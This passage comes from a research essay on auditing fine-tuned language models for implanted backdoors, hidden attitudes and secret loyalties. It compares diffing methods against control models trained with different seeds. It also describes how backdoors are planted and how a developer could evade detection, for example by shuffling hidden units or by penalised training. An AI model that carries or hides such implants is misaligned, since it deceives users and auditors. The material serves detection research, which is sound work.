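The last row is not a detection, because the control scored 2. An auditor with only the starting checkpoint would count it as one of the best detections in the table, since a refusal word tops the list. Both models were trained on refusals of harmful requests, and that training changed how they refuse, with or without a trigger that switched the refusals off. With all the weights trained, the backdoored model still scored better than its control, but Petrowitsch and colleagues call the gap small. Diff Mining, the output-based method,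 got this case backwards, ranking a refusal word 895th for the backdoored model and 5th for the control.

The other apparent detection concerned the triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues designed a method that looks for them in the reading weights, the matrices that take in the model's internal state. In training, such a matrix changes by a sum of terms

ΔW ≈ Σ_p g_p h_pᵀ,

where h_p is the activation that the matrix read at position p of the training text and g_p is the error signal there. The change therefore consists of activations that occurred during training, and the trigger was in the training prompts. The method scores every token in the vocabulary by how closely its activation matches the strongest directions in the change.

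The method ranked BadMagic first of 72,558 tokens under both ways of training. It ranked a classical-music word second for the music backdoor and a Musk word first for the Musk backdoor. With random directions in place of the real ones, the same triggers ranked between about 4,000th and 20,000th. But in the controls, the method also ranked BadMagic first both times, a music word third and a Musk word second. It ranked the DEPLOYMENT trigger lower in the backdoored model (811th) than in the control (106th). Triggers can rank high in the controls because the method finds what a model learned to detect, and the controls were trained on the same prompts.

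A cruder technique did distinguish the suspect model from the control in one case. It appends every token in turn to three ordinary prompts and measures how much each changes the first token of the suspect's answer, relative to the starting checkpoint. This sweep ranked the trigger 2nd in the BadMagic model with all weights trained and 19,424th in the control. The sweep measures a word's effect on the model's output, which is presumably why exposure to the trigger alone did not give it a high rank in the control. The sweep missed the other backdoors, including the adapter version of BadMagic.

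### A negative view of one public figure

The Musk backdoor is the closest of the five to an implanted preference, because the model has an undisclosed attitude to a named person and no secret password. Of its 2,483 training examples, 496 were about Musk, under names including "the Tesla CEO". The answers in these examples criticised him through tone and judgement without inventing facts. Questions about 20 other public figures had neutral answers, so that the model would not learn to criticise everyone.

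The implant worked. A judging model rated every answer to new questions about Musk as negative, and 97% when the question called him "the SpaceX founder", a phrase that was not in the training data. On ordinary prompts, it rated 1% of answers as negative. The control model was trained on neutral answers to the same questions, so its training covered Musk just as much.

No single word names a negative attitude, so Petrowitsch and colleagues used a set of 12 words, including "promises", "broken", "erratic" and "reckless". Their best method ranked one of them 20th for the backdoored model and 3,143rd for the control. For Diff Mining, the ranks were 116th and 1,641st. The activation-based method failed, with ranks of 2,209th for the backdoored model and 1,477th for the control.

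The list of likely triggers for the backdoored model began "musk", "assistant", "elon", "tesla" and also contained "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett". The top of the control's list looks much the same, so an auditor can conclude from these names only that both models trained on questions about public figures. The words of judgement in the backdoored model's list are better evidence, because exposure to Musk did not bring them up in the control. However, the first such word is in 20th place, and nothing in the list connects it to Musk.

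Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once and did not measure how much the ranks vary between seeds. They advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. It would be surprising if a new seed moved a word from 3,143rd to 20th, but they have no measurement to rule it out. The smaller gap between 7 and 44 in the BadMagic case is even harder to judge.

The paper lists other limits that matter for an audit. Triggered examples made up between 20% and 50% of each training set. A few hundred conversations among the retailer's 40,000 would be about 1%, so the strongest directions of the weight change might reflect only the ordinary training. All the results come from one model family at one size. The paper also tests versions of the backdoors trained to evade the diffing methods, and no method tested found every one. A matched control also does not show what a harmless fine-tune meant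 to teach the same content, such as a model for a whale museum, would look like.

### Why an auditor cannot build a matched control

Building a matched control requires knowing which examples carry the implant, but the retailer's auditor does not have those examples. If the auditor rewrote every answer that mentions the insurer in the declared files, the resulting model would test only the data the developer chose to disclose.

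With a tip about the insurer, the auditor could instead add some invented, neutral conversations about it to the declared data. This would imitate a developer who trained on extra insurance queries and forgot to declare them. But the auditor would have to guess how many conversations to add, how long they should be and where to place them in the run, and these guesses affect the result. Python files are long, so when Altaf gave the code run the same number of tokens as the instruction run, the code run took less than half as many training steps. Matching the number of steps took about two and a half times as many tokens and raised the stable rank on Qwen from 0.094 to 0.114. That increase is about five times the largest gap between the three kinds of normal text on that model.

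Some auditors vary the entity and keep the model the same. In *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* (2026), a hackathon participant gave a 7-billion-parameter model with an implanted loyalty the same business and legal scenarios under two different entity names. The model recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for one entity and made excuses for the other's market power. This rules out that the model is lenient with everybody but, like comparing insurers within the suspect model, does not show whether ordinary training made it lenient with that entity.

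Controls retrained from the declared recipe avoid the guesswork because the declaration specifies the data, the number of steps and other training details. They also handle cases like the whale museum. If the retailer's files contain honest reasons to recommend the insurer, every control learns from them too, so the suspect stands out only if it favors the insurer more than the controls do.

Recipe controls have the disadvantage that, unlike a matched control, they aren't trained on the implanted prompts. Suppose the developer of the Musk model had declared everything except the 496 examples about him. The trigger search would probably rank "musk" near the top for the suspect and far down the list for every recipe control, and the auditor would rightly conclude that the declaration is incomplete. But the matched control shows that the result would have been the same if the missing examples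 had been neutral.

The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing a better statistic. Laboratory experiments with matched controls show which statistics respond to mere exposure and which respond to the attitude itself. The Musk case suggests that a search of the reading weights responds to exposure, while the rank of judgement words responds to attitude. An auditor who uses a statistic that responds to attitude is less likely to mistake a forgotten batch of data for an implanted preference, though an undeclared batch of honest criticism would still look like one.

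### A perfect score against one control

*LoyalLens* (2vane, 2026) reports a white-box detector that seems to need only one control. The project trains two models on the same prompts, one with answers that favour a fictional principal and the other with neutral answers. The two training sets differ by only about 120 answer tokens. A linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations, then learns to tell which model an activation came from.

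The probe reaches an AUROC of 1.00. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random activation from the loyal model higher than a random one from the control, so 0.5 is chance and 1.00 is perfect. The separation holds even on prompts that never mention the principal. 2vane contrasts this with the black-box audits by Lamerton and Roger, which found nothing in models of the same family unless the auditor knew the principal. The result also holds on a second model family, SmolLM2.

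The project is worth considering but should carry little weight. It came from the *Secret Loyalties Hackathon*, a weekend research sprint in July 2026. 2vane has published the detector with tests but shares the code that implants the loyalties only on request, so outsiders cannot easily rebuild the models. Another project from the event, *secret loyalty organisms*, covers five categories of principal and also pairs its loyal models with controls from the same recipe.

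2vane considers the objection that any two fine-tunes might be separable, and replies that these two differ by only 120 training tokens, so only the loyalty can explain the separation. This is a good answer to the suggestion that different subject matter is responsible, but it does not address chance. If the two runs had different seeds, they also differed in every random choice the training program made. If they shared a seed, the 120 tokens still changed the weights at an early step, and so every later step, and any other 120 tokens might have done the same. Hardware noise adds a little more variation.

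A small accident of training can be enough for a perfect score, because a probe can pool tiny differences across many directions. Suppose that on every prompt the control's activations are those of the loyal model plus a constant shift. Suppose too that, after rescaling, activations vary from prompt to prompt by one standard deviation in each of n independent directions, in a bell curve. If the shift is δ standard deviations in each direction, the best linear probe achieves

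AUROC = Φ(δ√n / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With δ = 0.15 and one direction, that is 0.54, barely better than guessing. With the same δ and 1,000 directions, it is 0.9996, which rounds to 1.00. Real activations are messier than this, and the probe needs enough examples to find the shift. Still, models of this size have more than a thousand numbers in each activation, so a shift far too small to affect behaviour could separate two models completely.

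More prompts make the AUROC more precise and narrow the error bar on a single model, but neither accounts for the variation between training runs. Repeating the experiment on a second model family doesn't help much either, because if any two fine-tunes can be told apart, this will be true in every family.

2vane also found that the direction that separates one loyal model from its control does not work for another principal, and so claims only to detect one principal at a time. This could well be because loyalties to different principals look different inside a model, but we would also expect it if each probe had learned a chance difference between one particular pair of runs.

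Altaf offers indirect evidence that a probe might also separate two innocent models trained with different seeds. For each weight matrix, the analysis compared the 16 strongest directions of change in two fine-tunes, on a scale where 1 means that they span the same space and random directions score 0.02 to 0.04. Two runs on the same kind of text with different seeds scored only 0.26 to 0.32 on Qwen and 0.34 to 0.51 on SmolLM2. Preference training on genuine labels scored 0.28 against a second run of itself and 0.27 against the half-swapped control, so changing what the labels taught altered the directions about as much as changing the seed did. The second runs also drew a fresh sample of data, which probably lowers the overlap. These figures describe weights, not activations, so they make it plausible that a probe could separate the models but do not show it.

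The direct test takes little work compared with the original experiment. It needs one more control, trained on the same neutral answers with a fresh seed, and a probe trained to separate the two controls. If that probe also reaches 1.00, the loyal model's score is no evidence of loyalty. If it stays near 0.5, 2vane's claim becomes much stronger.

An auditor with N recipe controls can build this check into the audit. For each of the N + 1 models, including the suspect, they train a probe to distinguish it from the others and measure the probe's AUROC on held-out prompts. Since the procedure treats every model alike, the rank formula from the previous section applies. If every probe separates its model perfectly, all N controls tie with the suspect and p = 1, which is correct because an AUROC at its maximum can't show whether the suspect differs more than the controls do. It would be better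 to record a measure without a ceiling before looking at any model, such as the size of the shift, and test whether the suspect's shift is larger than those that seeds alone produce.

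## Which measurement to compare across the controls

The rank formula gives a valid p-value for any statistic that the auditor fixes in advance, even a useless one. An auditor who compared the average length of the models' answers would accuse few innocent developers, but would also miss almost every implanted preference. A good statistic varies little between innocent controls and moves a lot when someone has implanted a preference, so its quality depends on one ratio:

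separation = (average score with the implant − average score of the controls) / standard deviation of the controls.

The 19 invented controls from the earlier example recommended the insurer in 75 of 1,000 chats on average, with a standard deviation of 27. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the implant shifts them without changing their spread. A suspect with a separation of 1 then outscores all 19 controls 23% of the time, rising to 56% for a separation of 2, 85% for 3 and 97% for 4. The implant therefore has to add about 80 recommendations per 1,000 chats for the auditor to have an 85% chance of catching it. Running more test chats would barely help, because most of the spread comes from training.

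Counting recommendations also works only if the test chats bring out the behaviour. Measurements of activations or next-token scores can detect traces of a preference on text that never triggers it, and measurements of weights can do so without any text.

### The size and directions of the weight change

The simplest statistic for a weight matrix is the size of its change ΔW,

‖ΔW‖ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

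where the σ's are the singular values of ΔW. Size depends mainly on the learning rate, the number of steps and the amount of data, which the controls copy from the declared recipe. A few hundred extra conversations among 40,000 would hardly affect it. Size is more useful for checking the declared settings, since a developer who misreported the learning rate would probably stand out.

The directions of the change say more about its content. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into simple pieces, with the strongest first:

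ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Petrowitsch and colleagues apply this to the matrices that write to the model's internal state. If such a matrix receives the activations m, fine-tuning makes it write the extra vector

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

Each v is a pattern that the matrix now responds to, the matching u is the direction it writes in response, and σ is the strength of the response. To find out which words a direction u promotes, they decode it as if it were the model's final internal state:

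s(u) = W_U norm(√n · u / ‖u‖).

Here n is the number of entries in u, norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before its output, and W_U is the matrix that turns the final state into one score per token. An auditor with a tip about the insurer could take the score of the insurer's name for each of the four strongest directions of every writing matrix and use the largest score as the measurement.

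A fresh seed can change this decomposition for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. The signs are arbitrary because (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decode both u and −u. If two singular values are close, another seed can also reverse their order, so the suspect's first direction may correspond to a control's second. Taking the largest score over several directions avoids this problem. For low-rank adapters, where ΔW = BA, two runs can produce quite different A and B but nearly the same product, so the auditor should compare the products.

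The suspect and the controls inherit the order of their hidden units from the shared starting checkpoint, so the auditor can subtract weights entry by entry. Shuffling a layer's hidden units, and reordering the matrices that read and write them to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged but makes ΔW large in every direction. A dishonest developer could do this before handing over the model, and in the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues it hid backdoors from the weight-based methods. However, the shuffled model would have a far larger ‖ΔW‖ than any control, which is a good reason to record size as well.

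Controls also help with a flaw in the decoding. The formula for s ignores what later layers do to a direction. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to correct for this with the J-lens, a matrix that estimates how a direction in one layer affects the last layer. It ranked the target words higher within most single layers, but it rarely helped once they combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated words in many of them. An auditor with controls can largely ignore those words, since they should score high in the controls too.

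### The mean activation difference on ordinary text

The Activation Difference Lens is the method with which Minder and colleagues found the traces of narrow fine-tuning. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text and calculated, for each of the first five tokens,

δⱼ = average over all texts of (hⱼ in the suspect − hⱼ in the starting checkpoint),

where hⱼ is the activation at token j in the middle layer. The auditor can decode δⱼ with the same formula as before and use the score of the insurer's name as the statistic. The sign is meaningful this time, because δⱼ points from the checkpoint to the suspect. Minder and colleagues found that the most informative position differed from model to model. An auditor who looked for the best position only in the suspect would give it an unfair chance to stand out, so the rule has to be the same for every model, such as the largest score over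 the five positions.

They got clearer results with Patchscope, which inserts a scaled copy of δⱼ into a model while it processes a short prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts. Another language model chose the scale separately for each fine-tune. In a test, the same automatic procedure would have to choose the scale for every control. Petrowitsch and colleagues avoided choosing a scale by keeping the results for all 30 scales at each of the five positions.

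The length of δⱼ mostly reflects the theme that all the training examples share, so it is a poor measurement to compare across the controls. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δⱼ and replaced it with the original model's. This made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them better at predicting unrelated web text. Fine-tuning seems to have made the models predict their training topic even in unrelated text. The retailer's model and every control would similarly learn to predict text about customers with missing parcels, so δⱼ would be long for all of them, and the insurer would contribute very little to its length.

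The subtraction makes sense only because the models share a starting checkpoint. Models trained from separate random initializations could store the same idea along unrelated directions, whereas fine-tunes of one checkpoint mostly keep its directions. This holds better for some models than others. One of the three, Gemma 3 1B, had drifted so far from its checkpoint that replacing its activations along almost any direction did harm. Retraining a model like that with a new seed might also shift its activations considerably.

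### The tokens that fine-tuning promotes

Diff Mining compares logits, the scores that a language model gives to every token in its vocabulary before it picks the next one. For a token v after a text x, the method computes

Δᵥ(x) = logit of v in the suspect − logit of v in the starting checkpoint.

It does this at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens with the largest Δᵥ, then counts how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears on. The auditor can use the count for the insurer's name as the statistic. If the name is several tokens long, they can compare the probability of the whole name instead.

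Any fine-tune promotes some tokens far more than others, so the insurer's count shouldn't be compared with chance, which would put each token in a vocabulary of 150,000 on about 20 lists. *Diff Mining* examines a model with 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, the models that grade answers during training. One is that reward models give higher scores to answers that include the atomic number of any chemical element they mention. The words "calcium" and "for" each appeared on 7.7% of the lists.

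Other examples in the paper show that ordinary training can promote particular words. A Llama model trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek R1, promoted "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Mixing ordinary web text into the training data often promoted pornographic words. Controls trained on the same data would presumably promote the same words. The paper averages some results over several random seeds, but it uses the seeds to select reference texts, not to rerun the training.

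The lists depend only on the order of the differences, so a fine-tune that moved the logits twice as far in the same direction would produce the same lists. This should make the count less sensitive to a misreported learning rate than ‖ΔW‖ is. A new seed can still push a token on or off a list when many tokens are nearly tied for the last places. The models share the starting checkpoint's vocabulary, and the same starting logits are subtracted from each model's logits, so the counts remain comparable even if a developer has shuffled the hidden units.

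The results depend heavily on the choice of text. On Spanish and other multilingual text, Diff Mining found colour words, matching a planted belief that reward models like colour words in Spanish answers. On school mathematics problems, it found "odds" and "probability", matching a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor with a tip about the insurer should therefore include customers' questions about insurance, and must use the same texts for every model.

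Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use logit differences to generate text. At each step, they sample the next token from

log p(v) ∝ (1 + β) log p_suspect(v) − β log p_start(v),

with β = 1, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. They skip the chat format and start the model off with nothing at all or with a single word such as "The". From 50 such texts per model, a second language model writes a description of the training content. These descriptions included specific planted facts for most of their 20 models.

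The generated texts also often mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to plant. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and used her as the expert on subjects from cake baking to Roman concrete. She appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents in four of the five sets. In the cake-baking set, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents, yet about half of the generated texts named her. An auditor looking for a hidden preference could easily mistake her for a principal. Controls trained on the same documents would probably name her too, although nobody has checked how much the rate varies between seeds.

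### Searching 500 names at once

Without a tip, the auditor has to consider every company, politician and government that someone might want the model to favour. If that list had 500 names and the auditor tested each at a significance threshold of 0.05, a model with no implanted preference would produce about 25 false alarms.

With 500 tests, the Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% by lowering the threshold for each test to 0.05/500 = 0.0001. Since the smallest possible p-value with N controls is 1/(N + 1), the auditor would need at least 9,999 controls to reach that threshold.

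A different correction needs only 19. Let Xᵢₑ be the score of model i for name e. The auditor standardises each score against the other models, then keeps the largest:

Zᵢₑ = (Xᵢₑ − average of the other models' scores for e) / (standard deviation of the other models' scores for e)

Mᵢ = the largest Zᵢₑ over all 500 names.

The suspect's M is then ranked among the controls' with the usual formula, so there is one test instead of 500. If the suspect is innocent, it and every control have the same 500 chances to look odd, so all 20 models are equally likely to have the largest M. Statisticians call this the max-T method.

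Here is a small invented example with four controls and three names. The numbers are recommendations in 1,000 chats.

| Model | Courier | Bank | Insurer | Largest standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 210 | 50 | 70 | 6.3 (insurer) |
| Control 1 | 180 | 40 | 30 | −0.5 (courier) |
| Control 2 | 260 | 60 | 34 | 1.9 (bank) |
| Control 3 | 220 | 45 | 26 | 0.5 (courier) |
| Control 4 | 130 | 55 | 40 | 0.7 (bank) |

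The controls' scores for the insurer average 32.5, with a standard deviation of 6.0, so the suspect's score of 70 is (70 − 32.5)/6.0 ≈ 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. No control scores that high, so p = 1/5, the lowest value possible with four controls. If the auditor had compared each model's largest raw count instead, that would have been the courier count for every model. Two controls have a higher courier count than the suspect, which gives p = 3/5. The courier count varies so much between innocent models that it would hide the suspect's high score for the insurer.

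The auditor must standardise the suspect and the controls in the same way. If each name's average and standard deviation came from the controls alone, each control would affect the values used to standardise it, but the suspect would have no effect on its own. A control with an unusual score pulls the average towards itself and widens the standard deviation. With 19 controls, no control's standardised score could exceed 18/√19 ≈ 4.1, while the suspect's would have no limit. If the 500 scores vary independently and are normally distributed, an innocent suspect would beat all 19 controls in roughly four audits out of five, when it should do so in one out of 20.

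If 19 models never mention a small insurer and one mentions it twice, the standard deviation across the 19 is zero and the other model's score is infinite. Adding the same small constant, chosen in advance, to every standard deviation prevents this.

Searching over many names reduces power. With one known name and 19 controls, a suspect needs a separation of a little under 2 to have an even chance of outscoring every control. With 500 independent names it needs about 5, because the highest of 19 × 500 innocent scores is usually that large. A credible tip or a short list of names therefore helps a lot. A principal who is not on the list will go unnoticed unless a related name on it happens to score high.

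The auditor can combine different kinds of measurement by adding them as extra columns, which helps against a developer who tries to evade one kind. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of their backdoors with a penalty for making the backdoor's words more likely on ordinary text. The penalty pushed those words far down the lists from Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens but hardly affected the weight-based methods. Shuffling the hidden units, or training only the layers that read the model's internal state, hurt the weight-based methods but hardly affected the other two. With three measurements of 500 names, the auditor has 1,500 columns but still needs only 19 controls. A developer could combine both kinds of evasion, though, and then every column might miss the implant.

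### When the result is a written report

An AI agent can look for differences between two models without a list of names. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that chooses its own prompts, sends them to two models for up to ten rounds, and then reports a difference or says that it found none. Google DeepMind ran it 50 times on each pair of models and got nearly 50 findings per pair. For example, it found that one of two Gemini Flash models kept naming the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne.

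Google DeepMind tested the agent on two copies of the same model and reports that false findings were rare. It does not report any tests on two fine-tunes from the same recipe without an implanted preference, which an audit would need. Two such fine-tunes do differ, so a careful agent should correctly report differences between them. The agent's instructions tell it to assume that the models are identical until it has evidence "at the 5 percent significance level". But the agent chooses its prompts as it goes along and performs no fixed test, so nobody can say how often it would raise a false alarm.

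In one trial, the agent examined a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. It found that the model gave shorter, plainer answers than the original and that the model was less likely to say it was an AI. Several of these findings held up when Google DeepMind checked them, but none was the planted behaviour. Google DeepMind attributes this to the way the model was trained, which seems fair, but a customer-service fine-tune would also have side effects like these. Controls would show which side effects come from the recipe.

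AuditBench has a similar gap. The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built must end every investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if any of them is right. It would presumably produce ten guesses for a model with no hidden behaviour too, and the success rate does not measure how convincing those guesses would be.

The auditor can still turn written findings into a test. One way is to run the agent equally often on each of the 20 models, always comparing the model with the starting checkpoint, and count the reports that describe favouritism towards some entity. Another is a line-up, in which the auditor puts each model's reports into a folder, shuffles the folders, and asks a judge who doesn't know which folder is the suspect's to pick the one most likely to come from a model with an implanted preference. The judge gets one pick and may use any reasoning,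 as long as nothing in the folders reveals which model is the suspect. If the suspect is innocent, the judge picks it with probability 1/20, so picking it gives p = 0.05. With 50 runs per model, this takes 1,000 runs of the agent.

### How small an implant can these methods see?

The strongest published results come from models whose fine-tuning data consisted almost entirely of the implant. Minder and colleagues diluted the implant by mixing 40,000 documents that planted a false fact with up to 80,000 ordinary web documents. Adding just 4,000 web documents weakened the traces considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B they disappeared. With equal amounts of both, none of their AI agents averaged above grade 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad topic. Dilution also weakened the implanted false beliefs, especially in the Llama model, so some of the loss came from a weaker implant.

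Adding 4,000 documents lowers the implant's share of the data from 100% to 91%. The trace fell by much more than the share did, which fits the explanation that the models had learned to predict one topic everywhere and stopped doing so when the data contained others. An auditor therefore cannot estimate the trace at a realistic share by scaling down results from narrow fine-tunes. Minder and colleagues also found few or no traces after the kind of broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

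Diff Mining works better than the Activation Difference Lens when planted text is diluted with ordinary text. Kocher's team, which developed Diff Mining, compared the two on versions of one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, trained with up to twice as much ordinary text as planted text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant words and helped an AI agent reach a better description. Even at the highest ratio, a third of the documents carried the implant, compared with about 1% of the conversations in the retailer's case.

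How the developer teaches the behaviour matters as much as the share. AuditBench contains some models trained on conversations and others trained on 40,000 documents that describe the hidden behaviour. On the models trained on documents, the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested identified the behaviour in over 80% of runs. On the models trained on conversations, it improved only modestly on ordinary chat, and this gain mostly vanished when the developers had used the stronger of two methods to stop the models from confessing.

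Comparing the models with their starting checkpoint has not removed this gap. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction of each weight change and examines the resulting model. This worked much better than earlier methods on the models trained on documents, but on those trained on conversations it worked no better than ordinary chat. Someone who wanted a customer-service model to favour an insurer would probably train it on conversations.

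These experiments measure whether an agent can recognise the implant by comparing the model with its starting checkpoint. A test against controls requires less, because the insurer's name only has to rank higher in the suspect than in the controls. None of the dilution experiments tested a share below a third or compared several controls, so it is unknown whether the name would rank higher at a share of 1%.

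The auditor can choose the statistic before looking at the suspect model. They can train a few extra models on the declared data plus 400 conversations that favour some other company, calculate how far each statistic separates these models from the controls, and use the one with the largest separation. If no separation exceeds 1, a test with 19 controls would miss most implants of that size.

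## How much models from one recipe differ from each other

An implanted preference is easy to detect only if control models trained from the same recipe score alike. In the retailer example, the standard deviation of 27 recommendations per 1,000 chats across the 19 controls is an invented figure. No published study appears to have measured how much a fine-tuned model's treatment of one company varies with the random seed. The closest studies measured refusals, accuracy, political opinions and misbehaviour. In some of them the seed hardly mattered, and in one it determined whether training worked at all.

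### What the seed fixes

Two runs of one recipe can differ for five reasons, and the seed controls four of them.

| Source | What varies between runs | Does the seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter initialisation | The random starting values of a low-rank adapter | Yes |
| Example order | Which examples the model sees together, and when | Usually |
| Dropout | Which units the program switches off at each step, a common way to prevent overfitting | Yes |
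| Sampling in reinforcement learning | The answers the model writes for itself to learn from | Only the random draws |
| Hardware | The order in which parallel processors add up numbers, and so how they round | No |

Adapter initialisation matters from the first step. The matrix B normally starts at zero and A starts with random values, so W + BA equals W and the model begins unchanged. Let G be the gradient, the matrix of directions in which the training error rises fastest. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η turns B into −ηGAᵀ, and the weights change by

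ΔW = BA = −ηG AᵀA.

Without an adapter, the first step would change the weights by −ηG. In a rank-16 adapter, A has only 16 rows, so the first step can change the weights only along 16 random directions, which differ between seeds. Training the full weights involves no such random initialization.

Hardware noise comes from rounding. A computer that stores about seven significant digits calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 as 1. Parallel processors do not always add in the same order, so tiny differences appear between runs even if every seed is the same. In reinforcement learning, such a difference can change one sampled word, then the rest of the answer, and then the score the model learns from.

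A seed may also control less of the randomness in training than its user expects. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, the seed set the starting weights and dropout but not the shuffling. All three runs in each group therefore saw the examples in the same order, and the paper reports its standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.011 as a lower bound. An auditor whose code has the same fault could train controls that are too similar to each other.

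Varying only one source of randomness may still capture most of the spread between models, though. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model from scratch five times in each of three ways. The final training objective had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two sources were independent and their variances added, varying both would give √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105. Following earlier work, the paper suggests that a little instability is enough to produce most of the variation between finished models. This may not hold for a short fine-tune, which gives small differences less time to grow.

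The auditor also has to decide which random choices belong to the recipe. *WinDOM* (2026) trains small models to find the right place to click on a screen, and its seed also selected 8,000 training prompts from a larger pool. If a developer drew such a sample once and saved it, the sample counts as part of the training data, and every control should use it. If the training program drew a new sample in each run, each control should draw its own.

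### A second pretraining run gives a different model

Language models are pretrained to predict a very large body of text before they are fine-tuned. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's later behaviour depends on the particular pretraining run. They pretrained 75 one-billion-parameter models, using 25 recipes with different bodies of text and three seeds per recipe. They then gave each model the same supervised and preference training twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

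Every model received 3,212 prompts that try to trick it into a harmful answer, and wrote 20 answers to each. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues recorded the share of answers in which the model did not refuse. The agreement between two models is the correlation between their two lists of rates. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even identical models would not correlate perfectly. To remove this noise, they divided the raw correlation r by the models' reliabilities,

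corrected r = r / √(ρₐρ_b),

where ρ measures how well a model's list agrees with itself when its answers are split into two halves.

| What the two models share | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The pretraining recipe, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining seed lowered agreement by 0.173, and different text lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three rows was the same for all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues also tested one recipe at 150 and 300 million parameters, where the drop between the first two rows was slightly larger than at one billion.

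They then pretrained one of the models twice more with the same seed, starting weights and data order. After the usual further training, the three versions agreed at 0.844 on average. For that recipe, models from different seeds agreed at 0.814 and models from the same run at 0.985, so repeating the seed made the models only slightly more alike. New hardware was not the main reason the reruns differed from the original, because the two reruns used the same machines and still agreed at only 0.851. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no measurable difference.

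Controls must therefore start from exactly the same checkpoint as the suspect model. A developer who has lost that checkpoint can't recreate it by repeating pretraining, even with a perfect record of the data and seed. The auditor also can't substitute another release with the same name and training text.

Chang and colleagues calculated how often each model failed to refuse across all the prompts, and split the variance between models by cause. The pretraining recipe accounted for 49% of it, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the seed of the later training for 19%. If an auditor trains 19 controls from a second pretraining run on the declared text, the controls share one run's quirks and the suspect has another's. With these shares and normally distributed variation, an innocent suspect would outscore every control about one time in five, instead of the intended one in 20.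 The estimate is rough, because the interval for the later-training seed's share alone runs from 11% to 37%.

The later seed can still matter despite the agreement of 0.984, because correlation compares the pattern across prompts and ignores the overall level. Two models can fail on the same prompts while one fails more often. A count of recommendations for an insurer depends on the level. The top of a ranking is also less stable than the whole list. Chang and colleagues sorted some of the prompts into 91 groups of 5 to 24 prompts each, and the group with the highest rate was the same in only 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run. Because the groups are small, some of the changes are sampling noise. An auditor who looked only at the company that each model favoured most would face the same problem.

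Chang and colleagues' agreement measure could help an auditor who doubts the declared starting checkpoint. It matched models to their own pretraining run in all 75 cases, and 50 random prompts were enough in 98% of trials. If the suspect agrees with the controls much less than they agree with each other, it may have come from a different pretraining run. This would work even if a developer had shuffled the hidden units to defeat a comparison of weights. But Chang and colleagues tested the measure only on models with the same later training, so an undeclared change in that training might also lower the agreement.

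They found that some hardware settings also belong in the recipe. To save time, they tried several ways of dividing the training state between processors, each for 50 steps. Even two runs with the same model, seed and settings had slightly different losses (the error that training reduces). One alternative setting moved the loss outside the range they had allowed for this noise. The loss was higher than in the two reference runs on 44 of 48 steps, which is too consistent to be explained by random rounding.

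### Different seeds from the same checkpoint

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, provide the clearest evidence on ordinary fine-tuning. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on two public instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing questions about safety. They used five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes over the data. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

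Of the 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes, the Llama model after four passes over Dolly varied most across its five seeds, with scores from 0.73 to 0.82. Five draws from a bell curve span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04, or 40 requests in 1,000. A typical combination would vary less. Part of the range comes from randomness in the answers themselves. When Fraser and colleagues questioned one fine-tuned model five times, its score varied more than the starting model's did.

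Fine-tuning on this benign data raised harmfulness with every seed, but smaller differences were less reliable. For example, the Llama models were more harmful on average when they sampled words more randomly, but a researcher using only one seed might have found the opposite.

The three Greek fine-tunes by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, trained with different seeds, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. All three answered the same questions and always chose their most likely next word, so the differences come from training, not from the choice of questions or the sampling of answers. Three runs are too few to measure the spread well, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation.

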